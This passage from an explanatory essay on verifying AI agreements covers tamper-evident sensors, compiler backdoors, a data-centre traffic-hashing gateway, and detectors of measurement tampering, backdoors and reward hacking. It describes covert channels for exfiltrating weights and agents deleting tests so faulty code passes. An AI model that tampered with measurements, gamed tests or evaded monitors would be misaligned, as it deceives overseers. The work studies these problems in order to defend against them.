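It also covers only attacks that disturb what the sensor measures. Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021) reports that a Greek team could interrupt and falsify data from networked seismic sensors. A seismometer can't detect an attack through the network, because the attack doesn't shake the ground. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban sends its data through encrypted connections, which makes such changes very difficult, but that protection comes from the cryptography, not the seismometer.

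A power meter is less able to detect tampering, because someone can cut through its case without changing the current in the cable. Other sensors have to detect the intrusion. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a Sandia protocol for treaty monitoring devices in which each device signs its data inside a tamper-responding enclosure. The protocol can be used with such sensors, including door switches, motion detectors and cameras. A camera that watches the approach to its own mounting is most like the seismometer, but it doesn't record an attacker who stays out of view.

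Both the seismometer and the enclosure must act before the attacker succeeds. Drilling a borehole may take hours, but a fast tool might get through a thin case in a fraction of a second. If detecting the intrusion and erasing the key take a total of 2 milliseconds, the case must delay the intruder for longer than that. The enclosure must also detect the tool, and Christiano made the same point about the tag in the diamond.

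### Comparing independent tools

Programmers face a version of the circularity objection when they compile software. A compiler translates readable source code into the instructions that a computer runs. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly inserted a backdoor into a login program. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it inserted the malicious code into the new compiler too, so nobody could find the attack by reading the source code or remove it by recompiling with the same compiler.

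David Wheeler's answer was to use a second, independent compiler. The tester uses it to compile the suspect compiler's clean source code, then uses the resulting compiler to compile the same code again. If the suspect compiler really came from that code, and compiling always gives the same output for the same input, the final result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. Hidden instructions in the suspect compiler will make the two differ.

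The second compiler may have faults or even its own malicious code, as long as these don't produce a corruption matching the one in the suspect compiler. The test replaces the assumption that one tool is uncorrupted with the weaker assumption that two tools are not corrupt in the same way. The weaker assumption is usually easier to support, particularly if rivals made the tools or one was made long before the other. It must still be taken on trust, so the objection still applies to it.

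Two independently built meters on the same cable allow a similar but less exact comparison, because noise can hide a small falsification. Averaging many readings would help reveal a constant shift, but calibration drift in the meters could produce the same result.

Comparing how instruments respond to deliberate challenges may reveal more than comparing their ordinary readings. Berkeley Lab's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 paper by Li, Vavrek and Peisert on using tests between detectors to find tampering in instruments that measure gamma radiation. A similar test in a data centre could apply the same sequence of electrical loads to two meters. It would still miss a failure that affected both meters in the same way.

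### What an all-clear is worth

A Verifier is usually somewhere between certain that the channel is intact and certain that it is useless, but Step 1 of the objection allows only those two cases. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, shows how much the Verifier's confidence in the channel matters.

Suppose the probability of wrongdoing is 0.1 before the Verifier looks at any readings. On an intact channel, the monitor detects wrongdoing with probability 0.99 and raises a false alarm about an honest Prover with probability 0.02. Let c be the probability that a wrongdoer controls the channel, in which case it always reports an all-clear. An all-clear then has probability c + 0.01(1 − c) if there is wrongdoing and 0.98 if there isn't. After an all-clear, the probability of wrongdoing is

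0.1 × [c + 0.01(1 − c)] / {0.1 × [c + 0.01(1 − c)] + 0.9 × 0.98}

| Chance that a wrongdoer controls the channel | Probability of wrongdoing after an all-clear | Probability of wrongdoing after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.054 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.102 | 0 |

An all-clear lowers the probability of wrongdoing from 0.1 to 0.002 if a wrongdoer would almost never control the channel, but only to 0.054 if a wrongdoer would control it half the time. If a wrongdoer would always control the channel, the probability rises slightly to 0.102, because an honest Prover sometimes triggers a false alarm and this wrongdoer never triggers any alarm.

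An alarm remains informative even when c is 0.5, because a wrongdoer has no reason to forge evidence against itself. This assumes that nobody else can cause false alarms to incriminate the Prover. The Verifier can therefore be fairly sceptical when a meter reports no problem and still have good reason to act on its alarms.

A better detector would make an all-clear only slightly more trustworthy. With c at 0.5, raising the detection rate from 0.99 to 0.999 leaves the probability of wrongdoing after an all-clear at about 0.054, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from a corrupted channel. Money would be better spent on reducing c.

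More readings don't solve the problem either. Suppose the monitor makes 100 checks, its errors are independent, and c is still 0.5. If all 100 results are clear, the probability of wrongdoing rises to about 0.30, because an honest Prover would have only a 13% chance of getting through 100 checks without a false alarm. A careful wrongdoer would forge false alarms at the normal rate, which would keep the probability near 0.053 however many checks there were. Either way, the Verifier couldn't learn from the record that the channel was sound, just as Roxanne couldn't learn from her gauge that it was reliable.

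The value of c has to come from elsewhere, such as inspections, the cost of defeating the device, or trials in which skilled people try to deceive it. Suppose c starts at 0.5 and an inspector examines the meter with a method that detects control of the channel 95% of the time. If the inspector finds nothing and the monitor gives one all-clear, the probability of wrongdoing falls to about 0.003, compared with 0.054 without the inspection.

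A wrongdoer who controls the meter may also control the inspector. If one in ten such wrongdoers do, the figure becomes 0.009. If all of them do, the inspection adds nothing and the figure is again 0.054.

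## Work through a monitor for all traffic in and out of a data centre

A Prover that secretly ran a forbidden job would usually want to get the results out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Naci Cankaya and four co-authors, proposes a gateway device that would send the Verifier hashes of everything that enters or leaves the data centre. The Verifier could later ask the Prover to account for a random sample of this traffic. Each side would rely on its own processors, so the two sides would never have to agree that a particular chip was trustworthy.

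### Why a shared chip is a problem

The Prover may suspect that a signing chip supplied by the Verifier is spying on it, and the Verifier may suspect that one supplied by the Prover is signing false readings. A chip that both sides had checked would solve this, but checking one is very hard. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) surveys attacks on chips from design to manufacture and the available countermeasures, and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection.

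An attacker might hide a malicious circuit in a design the chip company licenses from someone else, or swap the silicon die during packaging. Another attack changes only the trace chemicals that give silicon its electrical properties. It adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so Cankaya considers it nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Software updates cannot repair any of these changes.

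Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several defences, with the strictest for the chips whose corruption would do the most harm, and having neutral bodies verify manufacturing. Rivals who need an agreement soon may not be able to wait for this. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The gateway instead extends Simmons's idea of linked authentication, in which each participant trusts only the part it contributed.

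### What the gateway does to a message

When a customer sends a question to a language model, equipment at the edge of the data centre decrypts the request, which then passes through the gateway to a server. The answer goes back out through the gateway. A large data centre would probably divide this work among several devices.

The answer travels in packets, each with some content and a header that helps the network deliver it. The sender can choose some of the values in the header, and a dishonest Prover could misuse them. The gateway therefore normalises the traffic by overwriting these values and releasing the packets on a fixed schedule. An outsider who could guess certain values might hijack the connection, so the gateway must replace those with random numbers that neither side controls.

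The two sides produce these numbers with a coin-flip protocol. Each side's device picks a number and sends the other a commitment, such as a hash, that fixes the number without revealing it. Once both commitments have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the Prover picked 0110 and the Verifier 1011, the shared number is 1101. In practice, the numbers would be much longer, since anyone could work out a four-bit number by hashing all 16 possibilities.

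The result is random as long as one side picks at random. Whoever reveals last could refuse to continue after seeing an unwelcome result, so the rules would have to treat refusals as faults. The devices prepare the numbers in bulk and use them in a fixed order to avoid delaying the traffic.

A hash processor then computes one hash for each group of packets and sends it to the Verifier over a separate optical fibre. Both sides timestamp the hash when it arrives, so they don't depend on a clock inside the gateway.

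### Optical splitters as a root of trust

Each side has to check the other's equipment without being able to interfere with it, so the gateway uses passive optical splitters. In the simplest type, the glass cores of two fibres are fused so some of the light crosses from one to the other. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, keep the observer from sending anything back.

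| Component | Who relies on it | How the other side can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unit that normalises packets | Both | Each side watches its output and compares it with the agreed random numbers |
| Hash processor | The Verifier | The Prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic |
| Unit that re-sends the hashes on a regular schedule | The Prover | The Verifier's processor compares what it sent with what came out |
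| Splitters and isolators | Both | Inspectors from each side examine them |

The re-sending unit reassures the Prover that the Verifier's processor can't use the timing of the hashes to pass on secrets. Cankaya adds in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap's logic can be simple enough to inspect physically if the tap only collects evidence and a separate cluster does the complicated checks.

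Cankaya and colleagues describe this as placing the root of trust in physics. That description fits the splitters, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. If a proper inspection would destroy them, technicians could replace a few at short notice and send the old ones to a laboratory. But each side also needs a receiver to turn light into bits, and receivers contain sophisticated processors. Cankaya warns that securing the supply chain for such processors takes years, even when only one side has to trust them. The design therefore replaces a chip that both sides must trust with separate chips that only one side each must trust, which is easier but still expensive.

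The gateway also needs a secure way to report disagreements, which Cankaya lists as an unsolved problem. If the Prover's processor and the Verifier's disagree about a hash, the alarm has to reach the Verifier through a building that the Prover runs.

### Auditing a random sample

The Verifier can audit the traffic months after the gateway recorded it.

1. The Verifier picks a stored hash at random.
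2. The Prover gives a secure computer cluster the original packets, the customers' requests and the settings that the model used.
3. The cluster hashes the packets and compares the result with the stored hash.
4. The cluster runs the model on the same requests and checks whether it produces the same answers.

The hash comparison would detect a Prover that altered its records. If the Prover had instead passed off other data as the model's answers, the cluster would detect this by re-running the model.

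The Prover has to know which answers each hash covers. Suppose a hash covers 150 packets, each containing one token (a word or part of a word), and the model gives answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The hash then covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the Prover must supply both requests.

The formula for inspecting seals applies here too. If the Prover misreported a fraction p of the records, k random challenges will find at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 0.1%, 3,200 challenges have about a 96% chance of finding a misreported record, however much traffic there was. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips running for 90 days, 0.1% of the computing is about 3 × 10²³ operations, less than a third of the lowest threshold that Koopmanschap and Barten found in proposed bans. A clean audit would therefore be good evidence against sustained, large-scale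 misreporting.

A Prover that sends out one forbidden model is harder to catch. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 chips would send out at most 1,260 petabytes of answers a year. A one-terabyte model is less than a millionth of that, so the Verifier would need about 3.8 million challenges for a 95% chance of sampling part of it. At 2,000 tokens a second, the speed they assume, a single chip could re-run 3.8 million answers of 500 tokens in about 11 days. But if one honest answer in a million failed to match when re-run, the Verifier would have about four false alarms to investigate.

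The Prover must keep all the data in case the Verifier asks for it. Hard drives for 1,260 petabytes would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The storage estimate assumes a very wasteful format with one token per packet, so the real volume could be much smaller. However, it doesn't include a backup copy, which the Prover would want because losing the data would mean failing the challenge.

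The Prover may also worry that the hashes reveal its customers' answers. A language model typically has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered one token in a standard message, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 possible messages and see which hash matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a Verifier with one specialised chip could guess any meaningful sequence shorter than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets together would prevent this, but the cluster would have to re-run more computation for each challenge.

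### Why the same model gives different answers

Re-running a model often gives a slightly different result because chips round their calculations, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. For example, suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In AI chips, the order can depend on how many requests the chip is handling at once.

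Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial language models can give different outputs for the same input even when set to always choose the most probable token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different outputs.

Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that tolerates this variation. A language model gives every possible next token a score. In a common method of sampling, software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise. If the Verifier uses the same seed as an honest Prover, it adds the same noise, so their choices should differ only because of rounding. The gateway's coin-flip protocol could supply the seed, so neither side would choose it.

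When the choices differ, the check measures the gap

d = (ℓᵥ + T gᵥ) − (ℓₚ + T gₚ)

Here v is the token the Verifier would have chosen and p is the one the Prover reported. The model's score is ℓ, the noise is g, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choices are. If the Verifier's token has a total of 8.31 and the Prover's has 8.29, rounding could explain the difference. If the Prover's has 5.00, the Prover probably used a different model or different settings.

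The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens in each of nine configurations per model. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The check needed only 300 tokens to detect, almost without error, that someone had compressed a model's weights to 4-bit numbers, which makes the model cheaper to run but less accurate. The check can process a finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times as efficient as generating it.

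The check was less sensitive when the Verifier had to allow for different chips and software. With the largest model, one software package, even when run honestly, differed from the reference about as much as deliberately reducing the precision did, so the researchers excluded it from their main comparison. Even then, their standard score couldn't reliably detect a small increase in sampling temperature, although other ways of combining the scores worked better.

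These results make the check more useful for finding a systematic problem than for judging individual records. At a 98% match rate, an honest 500-token answer would contain about ten mismatches. Karvonen and colleagues report performance at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so 3,200 checks of honest records would produce about 32 false alarms.

*Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* examined models that attackers had designed to behave well at full precision and maliciously after compression. The paper reports that the check also flagged honest compressed models as adversarial. A mismatch can therefore show that the Prover didn't run the model as declared, but not whether the Prover meant harm.

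### What could still get out

The tolerance that protects an honest Prover from false alarms also lets a dishonest one hide some information. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how to limit this and tests a method on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. From its results, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a dishonest Prover could still hide about 0.1 bits per token. They then calculate the worst case for a data centre with 200,000 chips running at full capacity.

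| Remaining leak | Worst-case estimate | Time to send a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the model's outputs | About 40 megabits a second | Under 3 days |
| Faked failures | About 1 kilobit a day | About 22 million years |

Faked failures are no threat if the concern is a stolen or forbidden model, but they could still carry a short message each day, since a kilobit is about 125 characters of text. Variation in the outputs is a much more serious problem and is the paper's priority for further work.

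Their main remedy is to make inference reproducible, so that the re-run matches the original exactly and the Verifier no longer has to tolerate differences. They cite software from the Chinese company DeepSeek that makes a leading model's inference deterministic, reportedly with little loss of speed.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that the Prover may not need special software. If the Prover avoids certain operations whose order is unpredictable, it only has to record details such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Cankaya's program used such details to reproduce the rounding of several NVIDIA chips exactly, without access to the same hardware. It is a proof of concept, and he has not optimised its speed.

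Exact emulation matters because different chips round differently. When Cankaya compared outputs from two generations of NVIDIA chips, he could detect a different compression format, but not changes in how many requests a chip processed together or how the Prover had divided the model among chips.

Two papers suggest that exact replay is achievable. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) can reproduce an NVIDIA chip's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by using whole numbers, and gets identical results on both kinds of processor. However, the Prover would have to adopt this arithmetic, and the paper reports speed gains only over a basic version of its own engine. The published tests also don't show that exact replay would work for a leading model in an audit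 that the Prover is trying to defeat.

Training is harder to audit because each step depends on all the previous ones. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a method in which the auditor repeats the training, using a log of how the trainer's chips rounded numbers. If the results differ, a binary search finds the step where they diverged, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million steps. But repeating the training could take the auditor about as much computation as the original run.

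### Guarding the building

The gateway is useful only if data has no other way out. If someone ran a second cable around it or carried a storage drive out of the building, every hash would still be correct. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that someone else monitors the building.

That assumption makes cameras and inspectors necessary again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides monitor the entrances that chips pass through, and estimates that this would be feasible in under two years because data centres already have fences and cameras. Inspectors would probably install their own cameras inside, pointed at the chips. These cameras would need protected keys, seals and some defence against staged scenes.

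The circularity objection therefore still applies, but mostly to the building rather than a shared chip. This is an improvement, because people can inspect doors and cables far more easily than billions of transistors. It also makes the guards and inspectors more important, because auditing the gateway's hashes would not reveal their mistakes.

The cluster that re-runs the model needs even stricter protection because it handles the Prover's secrets in readable form. Cankaya proposes three small clusters inside the data centre, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. A verdict would leave only if all three agreed. To save money, each party could run the calculations on powerful chips that it doesn't trust and check the results on a small trusted computer. The trusted computer would withhold the Prover's claimed answer from the chips so that a corrupt chip couldn't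 copy it. Baker and colleagues suggest that guards trusted by the Prover control a room around the verification equipment and check that nobody leaves with an unauthorised storage device.

Even with perfect guarding, the gateway would not directly prevent forbidden work, because a Prover could train a model and keep it in the building. Detecting that would require compute accounting or taps on the links between servers. The design also does not limit what someone could secretly send into the data centre.

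Cankaya and colleagues report no hardware demonstration. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, but they expect a data centre with 100,000 chips to send out about 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Existing equipment suggests that dedicated hardware could handle this traffic. Other researchers have built a device that normalises traffic at 100 gigabits a second, and a reconfigurable chip costing about $4,000 could compute hashes at 410 gigabits a second using about 13% of its logic.

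No pilot of the gateway appears to have been announced since the paper came out in June 2026. In his later working draft, Cankaya says that the design still needs engineering validation and testing by skilled attackers. He adds that nobody has yet built the normalising unit directly into the circuits of a reconfigurable chip. HAIGL's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* page gives late 2026 as the expected date for the Oxford lab's first hardware design profile, with proof-of-concept systems to follow over time.

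A small demonstration would need only one AI server, a gateway and a verification server. Cankaya and colleagues expect it to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months. It could show whether the components work together, but testing the physical security would require a building and people trying to get data past its guards.

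## Move from authentic readings to a judgement about the AI system

Suppose every key, seal and guard has worked, so the Verifier has a complete set of authentic readings of real events. The Verifier still has to decide what the AI system was doing, and more than one answer may fit the readings.

### One record, several meanings

Suppose a signed power curve shows 90 minutes of the regular rise and fall typical of training. The operator may have been training a permitted customer-service model or a forbidden model of the same size. The amount of arithmetic depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of data, and hardly at all on what the data is about.

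A better meter wouldn't settle the matter. For two explanations A and B and a reading r, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | r) / P(B | r) = [P(r | A) / P(r | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If both explanations make the reading equally likely, the first ratio on the right is 1, so a Verifier who thought A was 20 times as likely as B before seeing the reading should still think so afterwards.

An agent's action log is more detailed but can be just as ambiguous. Suppose a signed entry shows that a coding agent deleted a failing test. The entry would record the same command whether the test was out of date or the agent deleted it so that faulty code would pass.

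Context often shows which of these happened. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts by a small language model to solve programming problems. For most of them, an AI judge compared the tests before and after the attempt, read the final files and decided whether the model had taken a shortcut. A second AI judge agreed in 95.9% of the 107,035 cases it checked, and people who audited 305 cases with AI assistance agreed in 97.0%.

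These labels describe what the files contained, not what the model was trying to achieve. The researchers also had 12 hidden tests per problem to check whether the code worked. People overseeing real work often have no such tests, so they may have to look inside the model.

### Redwood Research's benchmark

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research ran the first systematic test of whether a model's internals could reveal sensor tampering. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) started with models trained to predict measurements and tried to turn each one into a detector of whether good measurements reflected a good outcome.

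Each dataset has a trusted part, where the examples are simple enough for people to be sure that the measurements are correct. The rest is untrusted and contains harder examples, some with tampering. The detector's designers are not allowed to use the true outcomes for the untrusted examples. An example in which every measurement is good is a real positive if the outcome is also good, and a fake positive if the outcome is bad.

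One dataset represents the vault as short Python programs. Each starts with a list containing a diamond, which code written for a "robber" and a "protector" then changes. The three measurements are the greatest shine of any item, the greatest hardness of any item, and whether the printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond but an equally hard rock remains, and the protector has overwritten the code that reports the shine and the description.

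The researchers scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table also shows, on a similar scale, how well the original models predicted individual measurements.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Prediction score | Detection result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
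| Diamond in a vault | The list still contains the diamond | Shine, hardness and printed description | 0.97 | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI system in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | 0.92 | The best method beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | A passage meets a given condition | Whether a rewritten version has three features that the condition should trigger | 0.84 | The best method beat the baselines but fell short of a detector trained on the true outcomes |
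| Function correctness | A program is correct | Whether it passes each test | 0.77 | No method clearly beat the baselines |

Of the diamond dataset's untrusted training examples, 40% were real positives and 10% were fake positives, so anyone who accepted every set of good measurements would have been wrong one time in five.

The simplest baseline was to train a model on the trusted examples in the hope that it would learn to recognise the outcome. It could equally learn to recognise good measurements, since the outcome and the measurements always agree in those examples. Most of the other methods used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input.

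The most successful probe relied on examples of failed tampering, in which the measurements disagree. If one camera shows the diamond and another shows an empty pedestal, someone has probably interfered with a camera. The researchers trained the probe to distinguish these examples from trusted ones, then applied it to examples in which all the measurements were good. It was the best method on the stories and the text properties.

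Another method removed the information in the model's internal activity that best separated good measurements from bad ones, then trained a probe on the trusted examples. The aim was to make the probe use information about the outcome instead. A third method looked for positive examples that seemed unlike the trusted ones, on the assumption that tampering is more unusual than real success.

Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the best methods came to a detector trained on the true outcomes. For the diamond dataset, they write in their results section that none came close, but in their summary that four did. On the stories, some probes trained on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, meaning they usually rated fake positives higher than real ones.

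The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. Its models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, the researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves, and no system was trying to evade the detectors. Two datasets also lacked the strong traces that failed tampering might leave in practice. The results showed that a model's internals can contain useful evidence of tampering, but not that anyone could extract it reliably.

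### Good readings for the usual reason

Mechanistic anomaly detection means checking whether a model predicts good readings for the same reason as it did in trusted cases. Christiano set out the idea in November 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

The operators begin with cases in which the diamond appeared on camera because it was in the vault. They look for an explanation of how the predictor's internal calculations produce that picture. For example, the predictor may represent light reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new prediction shows the diamond, the operators check whether the same explanation accounts for that prediction.

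Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames. The picture doesn't change, but the usual explanation for this fails because the arrangement of atoms was not stable. It also fails if someone feeds old footage into the camera, because the picture no longer depends on light from the pedestal.

In the general version, f(x) is a number calculated from the model's output for an input x, such as the predicted probability that the diamond will appear. E[f] is its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the method estimates how much of f(x*) − E[f] the usual reasons account for. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs instead, so it could miss a familiar scene that the model processes in an unusual way, or flag a strange scene that the model processes normally.

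ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and thought it might be impossible to find explanations for a large model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes a related gap in the available tools, which can identify which features are active inside a model but not which mechanisms are.

Another difficulty is that a new kind of event can cause a false alarm even when nothing is wrong. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, describes a hypothetical robber who attacks with a swarm of tiny machines, and an AI system that defeats them with its own. The diamond stays in the vault, but for a reason not found in any of the trusted cases. The researcher suspects that even a new type of drill might cause a false alarm. Colleagues at ARC expected false alarms only for stranger events, but neither side could test its view because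 there was no working algorithm.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a question mentioned a character like Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned one like Bob. They trained detectors on easy questions that the models had answered without the faulty rule, then tested whether the detectors could recognise its use on harder questions.

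One method, which could also use the unlabelled test questions, had an average AUROC of 0.936 on a Mistral model but 0.791 on a Llama model. On tasks other than arithmetic, average scores for the Llama model were below 0.8 and often close to chance. Detection generally became harder when the researchers replaced the two names with 16 of each kind. Some of the earlier success had apparently come from recognising "Alice" in the prompt. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

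A newer method gets much better results on a different problem. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test it mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger. The method makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the model's error on trusted examples and on a new input. If the errors rise and fall together, the model probably handles both with the same mechanism. Otherwise, the method flags the input.

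The new method's AUROC was at least 0.98 on every language-model backdoor tested. One model had been trained further to make its backdoor hard to see in its internal activity. Four detectors that use that activity scored between 0.37 and 0.91 on this model, while the new method scored 1.00. This is strong evidence that the method can find planted backdoors in models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Sensor tampering that a system learned without an attacker's help could look different. The method also requires more computation than ordinary probes, and a trusted set in which both the model's reasoning and its answers are normal.

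For coding agents, Jiang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.997 for a detector that combines the model's internal states with features of the finished files. The score isn't comparable with those from the 2023 benchmark, because the detector learned from more than 26,000 labelled examples of shortcuts. The benchmark allowed no such labels because overseers may be unable to recognise tampering by a more capable system. They also tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

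In their experiments where an agent could edit the tests, detectors trained to recognise only successful cheating had AUROCs between 0.133 and 0.650 at recognising attempts. Training them on all attempts, including failed ones, raised this to between 0.962 and 0.998. An overseer who records a failed attack on a meter as an ordinary fault could therefore train a detector to miss attacks.

When the researchers penalised the agent for behaviour the detector flagged, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detector stayed accurate as the agent changed. This test addresses a weakness of the 2023 benchmark, which put no pressure on models to evade detection.

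*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor trained on two versions of a model, one trained on harmless data and the other entirely on examples of cheating, so individual answers don't need labels. The researchers then apply the monitor to versions whose training data contained between 5% and 90% cheating. To train such a monitor, an overseer would still need a model that cheats in a known way.

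*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses separate probes for whether a model considers a solution correct and whether it expects the solution to score well. In the vault, the equivalent warning sign would be a model that expects good footage but doesn't expect the diamond to be there. The labels for these probes come from the model's answers to structured questions, so false answers could make the probes inaccurate.

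### When two reasons look the same

All these methods assume that honest success and tampering leave different traces in the model, and that a practical test can tell them apart. The second assumption could fail, just as the Fermat primality test fails on 561, which passes although it isn't prime.

To see why 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes, take a = 2. The test is whether 2⁵⁶¹ and 2 leave the same remainder when divided by 561, which is easier to check for each of the three factors separately.

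- 2² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and 560 = 2 × 280, so 2⁵⁶⁰ also leaves 1.
- 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, and 560 = 10 × 56, so 2⁵⁶⁰ also leaves 1.
- 2¹⁶ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17, and 560 = 16 × 35, so 2⁵⁶⁰ also leaves 1.

Multiplying by 2 once more shows that 2⁵⁶¹ and 2 leave the same remainder when divided by each of the three factors, and therefore when divided by 561. The same argument works for every other a. It depends on the coincidence that subtracting 1 from each of the three factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Composite numbers that pass for every a are called Carmichael numbers.

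| n | Factors | Result of the Fermat test | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 559 | 13 × 43 | Fails for a = 2 | 12 does not divide 558 |
| 561 | 3 × 11 × 17 | Passes for every a | 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560 |
| 563 | Prime | Passes for every a | 562 divides 562 |

A better test does distinguish 561 from a prime. If n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. But 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 can't be prime. According to Christiano's Alignment Research Center essay, people didn't know how to do this until the 1970s.

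Ordinary testing might not reveal that a predictor had only the equivalent of the Fermat test. Below one million there are 78,498 primes and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so a number that passes the test for every base a is prime more than 99.9% of the time. But if someone searches for a multiple of 3, greater than 3, that passes for every a, every result will be composite, starting with 561. A search for plans that produce good readings could likewise favour tampering if the honest task is hard enough. A detector's high score on a fixed set of examples is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform when a capable system searches for exceptions.

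In late 2022, Christiano estimated a 20% chance of a theorem showing that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart. He knew of no clear counterexample, and primes didn't provide one because good tests for them exist. But the claim would apply to every possible computation, and counterexamples were hard to look for because "distinct mechanisms" had no precise definition.

A detector could be useful for years without any such theorem, so the estimate is not a forecast of how often detectors will work in practice. If no efficient test exists, however, rewarding a model for honest answers wouldn't help, because training could not produce a model that gives them. Studying the model's internals would fail for the same reason.

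### What authenticated sensors add

Better sensors can give these detectors a cleaner trusted set. If the trusted cases include tampering that nobody noticed, a detector may learn to treat it as normal. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that their method's performance declined gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the backdoor it was meant to detect. Sealed meters, physical challenges and early inspections could help keep tampered cases rare, but they would not make the trusted set more varied, so new but legitimate events could still cause false alarms.

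Authentication also rules out some explanations for a reassuring reading. Faking signed footage requires compromising or deceiving the sensor, and either may leave evidence.

The essay by the former ARC researcher discusses a proposal that uses such evidence. The operators could delete parts of a proposed plan and use the predictor to find what the cameras would then show. If an honest plan is only half completed, the diamond may be stolen, but all the cameras should show that it is gone. If the plan involves tampering, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty pedestal.

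Suppose a plan steals the diamond and includes a separate action to falsify each of k cameras. The operators keep the theft but delete each of the other actions with a probability of one half. The cameras will agree only if every falsifying action stays or every one goes, so the chance of an inconsistent picture is

1 − 2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 1 − 2^(1 − k)

That is 50% for two cameras, 75% for three and 99.8% for ten. If all ten cameras send unsigned footage to one computer, a single attack on that computer could falsify all of it, and deleting the footage would never produce a disagreement. Giving each sensor its own signing key prevents such an attack from falsifying all the footage, which gives the proposal a better chance of working.

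*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* raises several objections to the proposal. Trying every combination of deletions is impractical, since a plan with 100 actions has about 10³⁰ combinations. Random deletions avoid this problem when each camera needs its own falsifying action, but real plans may not have a separate action for each camera. An AI system might also hire people to do the tampering, in which case deleting the hiring step would remove all the tampering at once. If a robber attacks the cameras while an honest system defends them, deleting half of the defence would make that system look guilty of tampering.

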